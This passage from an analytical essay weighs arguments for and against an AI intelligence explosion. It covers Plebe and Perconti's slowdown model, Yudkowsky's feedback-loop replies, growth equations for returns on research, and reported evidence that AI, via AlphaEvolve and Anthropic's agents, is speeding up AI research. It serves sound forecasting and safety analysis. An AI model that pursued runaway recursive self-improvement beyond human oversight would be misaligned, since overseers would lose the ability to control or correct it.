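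*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore also uses geometric means, in which a high score barely makes up for a zero. For long-term memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding hallucinations (made-up answers). The ordinary weighted average is about 40, but the weighted geometric mean is 0.3. Whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or had barely started therefore depends on whether one ability can substitute for another.

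The memory gap is weak evidence for branching, because it is an old problem on which progress has been slow. Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. Hallucination is better evidence, because it became a major research problem only once models wrote fluently enough for people to believe them.

### How fast systems mastered new tests

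The ARC tests come closer to testing branching, because their designers keep adding new kinds of problem. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, with coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, where it must discover the rules and the goal by acting.

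AI systems took about five years to pass 50% on the first version of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, when the best systems scored in single digits. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% in December, almost nine months later, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Scores have risen sharply since. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on ARC-AGI-2.

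In the slowdown model, going from near 0 to 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in eleven months implies an improvement time of about seven and a half months. The comparison favors AI, since a set of puzzles is much narrower than a component such as "reasoning", and developers work hard on famous tests. Still, this pace is hard to reconcile with the decades that Plebe and Perconti assume in their examples.

Fast learning alone doesn't refute them, because in their equation the shortfall grows at any speed of research if components keep multiplying. ARC-AGI-3 also began much as their model would predict, with a new kind of problem and scores near zero. But systems passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in a fraction of the time they had needed for the easier first version, which the model doesn't predict.

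The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range. It combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can add harder tests without starting a new scale. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 153.1 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.5. The average gain was about 10 points a year up to Gemini 3 Pro and about 17 points a year after that. The second period lasted less than seven months, and a point on the scale doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of mental ability. Still, the scores show no general slowdown, which should be visible if there had been one.

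The results in mathematics, reading and novel puzzles therefore count against the prediction that matching human performance would get harder with each success. Hallucination, and perhaps sample efficiency, support branching better. The memory gap shows that shared training can leave an old component almost unchanged.

### How Plebe and Perconti revised their view

In *Plurality: The End of Singularity?* (2020), Plebe and Perconti reconsidered their scepticism in the light of deep learning. They now thought a new kind of singularity was possible, partly because of the way separate subdomains of AI combine. In 2012 they had expected the growing number of parts to slow research. The paper's bibliography lists several papers on neural networks that write programs, an ability they had found no examples of in 2012.

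They feared a "broken intelligence" that nobody owns or uses, not superintelligence. They thought this could happen because, as intelligence spreads through smart devices and the internet, its products may become detached from whoever produced them. They called this detachment the "bearer problem".

In *The Future of the Artificial Mind* (2022), Plebe and Perconti develop this into a worry about accountability. They describe a near future in which intelligence is everywhere but it is hard to say whose it is. They also call deep learning a renaissance after decades of stagnation, and write that it has surpassed human performance in visual recognition. Vision had been their main example of a field that keeps branching.

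By 2025 they and their colleagues thought the central question had shifted from whether machines can think to how they do it. In *Making sense of transformer success*, they write that how brains and language models understand and produce language is still essentially a mystery. In 2012 they had assumed that engineers would need clear ideas of what neural circuits compute before they could build intelligent machines. Engineers have since built machines that use language well without such ideas, so slow progress in explaining the mind no longer implies equally slow progress in building AI.

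## Why defenders of rapid takeoff expect acceleration

If engineers can build capable AI without first explaining the mind, the speed of a takeoff depends mainly on how much each generation of AI helps to build the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point against the slowdown hypothesis in 2012. He thought that Plebe and Perconti had left out this feedback loop and that their model would also have been wrong about the past.

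### The 2012 reply

In his reply to Plebe and Perconti, Yudkowsky compares the intelligence that a process produces with the "optimization power" that goes into it, meaning roughly the ability to steer events towards a particular kind of outcome. Engineers have this ability, and so, in a sense, does natural selection, since it produces organisms that reproduce far better than random DNA would.

He starts with evolution. If intelligence had become harder and harder to improve, the latest improvements should have taken the longest. The first brains appeared more than 500 million years ago, and *Australopithecus*, an upright African ape with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about four million years ago. But the step from *Australopithecus* to humans took less than a hundredth of the time between the first brains and *Australopithecus*.

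Yudkowsky argues that a roughly constant push has repeatedly produced growing results. As selection kept acting on our ancestors, their brains grew about fourfold, and he finds it odd to call the resulting gains less than proportional. He makes the same argument about technology. He doesn't claim that the growth was exponential, and thinks that specifically exponential theories of progress are probably wrong.

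He then makes a comparison with a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor. Each neutron in the pile produces, say, 1.0006 new ones on average. This relationship is linear, because twice as many neutrons produce twice as many new ones. But the new neutrons split more atoms in turn, so their number grows exponentially unless something absorbs them.

So far, human programmers have driven AI research from outside, so AI progress hasn't fed back into itself. Once AI designs AI, the output becomes the input. Yudkowsky argues that growth would then run away unless the historical curves turned sharply downwards just past the human level. He claims that nobody has devised a realistic model that fits the history of hominids and technology and still avoids an explosion once it includes this feedback loop. In his view, people who deny the explosion either ignore the loop or make up mathematics that would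 have mispredicted the past, and he puts Plebe and Perconti in the second group.

He is right that the 2012 equations leave out the loop. But he attacks a model in which intelligence brings diminishing returns, while in the chapter's model the shortfall grows because researchers keep finding new components. Natural selection never had a list of components to complete, so evolution has no comparable shortfall. The evolutionary record is evidence against an endless list, since selection added whatever separates a human mind from an ape's in a few million years, but it doesn't show how long people would take to find those additions.

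His final charge is also too strong, because a model can fit the history without predicting an explosion if natural selection and AI research have different returns.

### The growth equation

The disagreement is easier to follow with an equation. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system, and suppose that this system does the research that improves it:

dI/dt = cIᵖ

The constant c sets the initial speed, and p describes how the rate of improvement depends on the intelligence already reached. If p = 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. If p is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising. With I = 1 at the start and p not equal to 1, the solution is:

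I(t) = [1 − (p − 1)ct]^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is above 1, the bracket reaches zero and I becomes infinite at t = 1/((p − 1)c). Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but it may describe very rapid growth until it fails. The table uses c = 0.1 a year, so all three systems start improving at 10% a year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
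| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three curves are hard to tell apart after five years but differ enormously by year 19. A few years of data from the start of a feedback loop would therefore provide little evidence about which curve AI was on.

Chalmers's proportionality premise is that a more intelligent system is better at design in at least the same proportion. It doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially. If each new designer also works 10% faster than the last, the generations take 1 year, 0.91 years, 0.83 years and so on, and any number of generations fits into 11 years. The premise is therefore compatible with both steady exponential growth and an explosion.

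Chalmers gives little evidence for proportional returns. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) points out that he relies on one comparison, between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who designed nothing of the kind. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the comparison can't show that returns stay proportional over many generations. Chalmers also treats intelligence as if it were the same as the ability to design machines. Presumably some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and couldn't have done his work.

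### Folding in the loop

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expanded his one-page reply into a report of about ninety pages. He now called the main question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and admitted that he could make only vague, qualitative predictions about it. His method is to take a historical curve produced by a steady outside force and ask what would happen if the result supplied that force instead.

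The mathematics of this is simple, although he gives it in words. Let W be the total optimisation that has gone into a mind, and suppose that intelligence grows as I = Wˢ. Under a steady outside push, W increases evenly with time, so the historical record directly shows the shape of the curve. When the mind supplies the push itself, W increases at a rate proportional to I:

dW/dt = kWˢ

This is the same growth equation, with s in place of p. The loop turns a historical curve that bends upwards into an explosion, and a straight line into exponential growth. If the record had flattened out like a square root, with s = 0.5, the loop would turn it into a straight line.

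Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power, which he takes to happen every 18 months. If the researchers ran on the computers they designed, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling and need only nine months for the next, then four and a half, and all the doublings together would take no more than three years. He doesn't believe these numbers, partly because new chips need new factories. He expects an AI to improve its software first, or to spread to more of the existing hardware.

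The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent in this debate, distrusts curves that nobody has measured and prefers the "outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Although he is the sceptic in this exchange, he also expected growth that would look explosive to most people. He compares AI to the arrival of farming and of industry, after which economies grew much faster, and in 2008 he expected the next such change to bring an economy that doubles every week to every month.

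Yudkowsky replied with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that a trend can break when the conditions that produced it change. Moore's law describes what people achieve with brains that never get faster, so there is no reason for it to hold once the researchers speed up. This is a good argument against simply extending old trends, but it does not establish the new rate, and Yudkowsky concedes that models built on unmeasured quantities leave much room for error.

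How fast a process accelerates depends on the length of each cycle as much as on the gain per cycle, as the first nuclear pile shows. After Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later. A small share of the neutrons came from slow decays, and the pile needed these delayed neutrons to grow, which kept its growth slow. If the fast neutrons alone had reached the same multiplication factor of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster. In AI, a cycle includes training and testing a new system, which now takes people weeks or months.

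### Why r has to exceed 1

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure p directly. The efficiency of AI software is easier to define. It doubles when developers can get the same performance from half as much computing. Call this efficiency A, and let R be the cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R:

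A = Rʳ

Now suppose that hardware is fixed and AI supplies all the research:

1. The number of AI researchers that the hardware can run is proportional to A, because doubling the efficiency lets twice as many run at once.
2. Research input therefore accumulates at the rate dR/dt = kA.
3. Substituting for A gives dR/dt = kRʳ.

This is the same growth equation, with r as the exponent, and progress accelerates in percentage terms only if r is above 1. To double A, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. That ratio is less than 1 only when r is above 1.

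In the following table, the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Time for second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

Whether r is above or below 1 decides whether the process would eventually explode if nothing else intervened. Over a limited range, how far r is from 1 matters more than which side it is on. An r of 0.9, for example, still yields a thousandfold gain in under fifteen years.

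The derivation generously assumes that extra AI researchers are as useful as the first ones and have enough computing power for experiments, though a shortage is a real problem when hardware is fixed. If doubling A less than doubles the research input, the threshold for r rises. For example, if research input grows only with the square root of A, r has to exceed 2. The threshold also rises if people still do an essential part of the work. And r itself could fall as the best ideas run out.

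### What evolution can show about returns

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument is risky because it uses time to measure how much selection for intelligence took place. As our ancestors came to rely more on intelligence to survive, competition among them probably depended more on brains and less on teeth or muscle. Selection for intelligence would then have been much stronger, so rapid progress would not show that progress was easy.

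Yudkowsky accepts this in his 2013 report, but thinks returns can't have fallen far. His first reason comes from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s (not the exponent used earlier) has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. When it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, most would have disappeared, and evolution would have nearly stopped.

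His second reason is the size of the brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let a brain do the same work with less tissue. If more thinking had little value, selection would have shrunk the brain and saved the energy. Over the whole period the brain grew instead, so better brain "software" seems to have made additional tissue more worthwhile.

Both are fairly good reasons to reject steeply diminishing returns in human evolution, although Yudkowsky notes that mates who preferred cleverness might have rewarded small gains out of proportion to their use. He also concedes that stronger selection could explain why progress seems to have sped up, in which case the returns might have been only linear. In 2012 he wrote of increasing outputs from constant selection pressure. Feeding such outputs back into the process would produce an explosion, whereas feeding back linear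 returns would produce exponential growth at an unknown rate. And if cleverer hominids caused stronger selection for cleverness, the historical curve already contains a feedback loop, so adding another counts the effect twice.

There is also a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history, so an evolutionary step that looks easy to us might have been extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky answers this with an argument from Hanson. If many burglars each have five hours to open five very hard locks, the few who succeed will have spent roughly the same time on each lock, even if some locks were much harder than others. By that reasoning, a very unlikely step in evolution should take up a large part of the Earth's history, so the last few million years are too short to contain one.

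It is unclear how any of this applies to engineers. Yudkowsky would be astonished if people took eighty years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and then ninety more to reach the level of modern humans. He reasons that most of the human brain's structure is also present in a chimpanzee's, so anyone who could build that much should find the rest comparatively easy.

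The step from ape to human may be short for someone who builds brains, but AI developers have taken a different route. Their systems played chess and wrote programs before any robot had the physical skills of an ape. Yudkowsky himself cites chess programs as matching human performance by an unrelated method. The short step from ape to human is therefore weak evidence about how far language models are from superintelligence.

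### Brains or culture

Human success may also owe less to individual brains than the evolutionary argument assumes. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. A clever person born ten thousand years ago would have learned only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Chollet concluded that most of our problem-solving ability lies in the books, tools and institutions of civilisation, so a better brain by itself would not achieve much. He added that civilisation has long been improving itself, and its progress has been roughly linear.

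Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also rule out humans. Chimpanzees live in an environment too, and even the cleverest can't build rockets, yet humans have been to the Moon. The reply works against any claim that better brains never matter, but less well against the claim that they matter mainly by making culture possible.

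Yudkowsky stated that version himself in 2013. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold once, when they became able to pass knowledge on, and most of their lead over chimpanzees comes from the knowledge they have accumulated since. If so, improving an AI beyond the human level would bring no comparable leap. He answered that humans had probably not crossed every important threshold, since they still can't copy a skill from one brain to another or rewrite their own mental processes. It does seem unlikely that such a young species has crossed them all. But his reply includes no estimate of how large a gain the remaining thresholds would bring, and the leap from ape to human was supposed to provide that estimate.

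His favourite counterexample in 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with none of the knowledge of Go people had accumulated over many generations and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But Go has a clear winner and fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas an AI has to try a new training method to find out whether it works.

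Large language models have complicated the argument for both sides. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, so developers could give a machine culture in a few months of training, and Chollet's barrier was lower than it looked. But a system already trained on nearly everything people have written can't make the same gain again, and has to discover new things at whatever rate research allows.

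Yudkowsky also disputed that civilisation improves linearly, and pointed to world economic output, which has grown roughly exponentially. But he agreed with Chollet that science had recently made about the same progress per decade even though there were far more researchers. He blamed bureaucracy and the difficulty of coordinating many slow human minds, problems he wouldn't expect in a single AI.

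He gives the example of a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The game shows that more brains don't always help. That is also a problem for a takeoff that depends on multiplying AI researchers, because they would have to work well together in large numbers. Machines may be better at this than people, but the game doesn't show how much better.

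### Whether ideas run out too fast

Another explanation for the disappointing pace of science is that the easy discoveries come first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that bite readily are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

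Thorstad's evidence from computing comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual rate only because companies put vastly more labour and money into the research. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't solve this, because the remaining problems get harder whoever works on them.

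Ideas do get harder to find, but that isn't enough to prevent acceleration. The derivation of r already accounts for it. Even with r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research than the last, but the number of researchers grows by 100%, so progress speeds up. An objector therefore has to show that the research needed grows faster than the research that better AI adds.

Bloom and colleagues' own example suggests that a field can be far above the threshold even as ideas in it get harder to find. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. If cumulative research grew at about the same rate as annual research, the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research, which is equivalent to an r of about 5. This calculation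 is rough, and neither Bloom and colleagues nor Thorstad makes it here.

This is not an estimate of r for AI software. Transistors per chip don't measure research efficiency, and chip-makers need years to build a factory. Drug discovery, where the cost per drug has risen, suggests a much less favourable curve. The fields differ so much that only data from AI research can show which one it resembles.

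Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. He remarks that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

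That is a fair reply to anyone who equates computing power with intelligence, but whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, every additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Better software alone can also raise ratings. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 3,200 and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. A 500-point rating lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95%.

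Defenders of a rapid takeoff face the same problem. Exponential growth on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale, so a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially means little until someone specifies the scale. For p = 1.5, however, the equation yields infinite growth at year 20 even on a logarithmic scale.

Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. His most general argument is that claims like this start out improbable and need very good evidence, especially because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

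This seems right for a takeoff that lasts months and carries AI thousands of times beyond its starting point. Claims of a slower or smaller takeoff need less evidence. Chalmers allowed decades. A few doublings of research speed would change the world considerably even if the growth then levelled off, as population growth did after more than quadrupling the number of people since 1900.

### Bottlenecks

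A process with several necessary steps can't go much faster than its slowest step allows. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole runs only ten times as fast.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers, defended the intelligence explosion in the same volume that presented the slowdown hypothesis. According to Thorstad, they set the minimum for an explosion at a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. They took possible bottlenecks seriously, including money, hardware, software complexity, communication bandwidth and the slowness of experiments. Slow experiments are probably the biggest bottleneck for AI research, because a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish, and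 fixed hardware limits how many runs can go on at once.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's researchers by at most a factor of five. By the same arithmetic as Aghion's, about 2% of the work would take as long as before in the first case, and about 20% in the second. He has no data for either guess. If the share in the first case were also 20%, progress would be at most five times faster, however good the AI became.

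Yudkowsky also expects a capable AI to find ways around its bottlenecks, as economies have done when a resource ran short. Researchers already do this when they test an idea on a small model before a large one. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can find this out only by running the large experiment.

Physical limits are another obstacle. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that chips already risk overheating. These limits would restrain a takeoff that depended on better chips much more than one that came from better software on existing hardware. Software must have limits too, since every task needs some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows how far current AI is from them. If it is within a factor of ten, progress would stop after a short burst even if r were large.

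## How much AI now speeds up AI research

The feedback loop can't start without AI that improves AI. In 2012, Plebe and Perconti knew of no artificial system, even at a very early stage, that could design a new algorithm. They excluded "automatic programming" because those tools only helped people write code at a higher level of abstraction or from templates.

This was slightly too strong if taken literally. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis had used simulated evolution to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. His best network for 16 numbers needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design. But such methods worked only on small problems and did little to speed up AI research. Since then, AI has designed algorithms that its developers use to train further AI.

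### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It pairs language models, which propose changes to a program, with an automatic test that decides which changes to keep. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the test measuring fitness. It works like this:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
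2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model, which suggests changes.
3. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
4. The best of the programs that work correctly join the collection from which AlphaEvolve draws the next examples.

AlphaEvolve repeats steps 2 to 4 many times. If it kept only the highest-scoring programs, the collection would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this: AlphaEvolve can let several populations evolve separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A mediocre program with an unusual design can then survive long enough to lead to better ones.

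One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was to find a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. A computer that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules on a simulation of past workloads and measured how much capacity they wasted. DeepMind reported that the best rule, a short formula, recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

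AlphaEvolve also sped up a small, heavily used piece of code (a kernel) that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a feedback loop, though a weak one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm in the strictest sense. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which DeepMind called the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The method can be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, and for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns it saves about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's. Fewer multiplications don't necessarily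 make a faster program, but this is an example of what Plebe and Perconti couldn't find.

AlphaEvolve needs a good evaluator. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix kernels, circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's applications. In all of these, a computer can check a candidate quickly, and the score is close to what engineers want. Even in mathematics, where checking is often easy, experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Nobody can write an evaluator that measures within minutes whether a research question is worth asking.

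The Gemini result also shows that a large speedup in one part of training can have little effect on the total. If a 23% faster kernel cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

### How much of the work AI does

Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps, have let AI help with far more of the research process. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies that build the agents, and they benefit when it is favorable.

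Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced an index of its own automation in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

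Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to be only a product of the method, but outsiders can't check the index's actual value.

OpenAI instead reported a milestone. In September it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it published *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how AI was driving research inside the company. The intern can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people direct it and still set the research priorities. OpenAI's claim is also a self-report, and the word "intern" may suggest more independence than the system has.

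AI agents do best when someone else has chosen the question. In CORE-Bench, for example, an AI system is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

### From automation to speed

AI can do a share of the research without speeding it up. Anthropic could hand a quarter of its research to Claude and save only on salaries if Claude worked no faster than the people it replaced.

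Even a large speed-up of most of the work can have a limited effect. Suppose that AI speeds up 80% of research work tenfold and the rest not at all. In a project that used to take 100 days, the part that AI can't help with still takes 20 days, and the other part now takes 8. The project takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k:

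speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI became ten times faster again, so that k = 100, the project would go only 4.8 times as fast. Extending the original tenfold speed-up from 80% of the work to 90% would help more, making the project go 5.3 times as fast. This is why it matters so much whether AI can learn the parts of research it still does badly.

The same formula suggests that the 26% can't be the main source of any large speed-up at Anthropic. If Claude did that work instantly and changed nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead did it ten times as fast, and the roughly 64% of the work at AL3 went twice as fast, research would go about 2.2 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but the example shows that modest help with most of the work can speed up research more than full delegation of a small part.

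AI has not sped up every part of Anthropic's work. As Claude writes more code, the people who review it have become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An Anthropic study published in October 2026 found a similar constraint. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

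By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. A Russian report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), points out that these hours measure computing and tool use, not useful output. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

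The review bottleneck resembles the branching that Plebe and Perconti describe in that success at one task exposes the next problem. But branching adds new work, while review was always part of research and takes up a larger share mainly because the other parts now take less time. The bottleneck limits how much faster research can get.

People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools are much better now, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust later surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. METR's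 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, makes this criticism of staff surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

### Measuring the rate of progress

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids relying on how productive people feel. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) says that the card gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and that the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave one of about 1.7 times.

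From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it published the results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR's main figure is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models have therefore made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it includes the unreleased models.

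METR judges that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about this number. If the contributions are simply added, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI would have raised that to 2. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, which is consistent with this estimate.

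In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The gap between this figure and a twofold speedup for the company gives some idea of how much larger people's impressions of their own productivity can be than the gain in the company's progress.

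This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other tasks. The earlier rate may have been unusually low. And METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't examine most of the basis for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

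Data on public models don't clearly show the same acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than the 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, but the rate stayed constant while AI took over much more of the work. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration appears only when one includes models that companies haven't released. That may well be right, but METR studied only one company, and some of Anthropic's gain could come from catching up with competitors or moving ahead of them, which would not speed up the whole field as much.

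The surprise should also carry some weight. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

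### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI could double the rate of AI progress and the feedback loop could still die down on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as AI continuing to speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, so the paper and METR's assessment are not fully independent.

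Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

r × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from software efficiency) > 1

The estimate for the first quantity, the return to research effort (r), is about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling every year. The estimate for the third rests on Epoch's data on how scores rise with training compute, and on the assumption that more efficient software helps as much as more compute. This gives a value of 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

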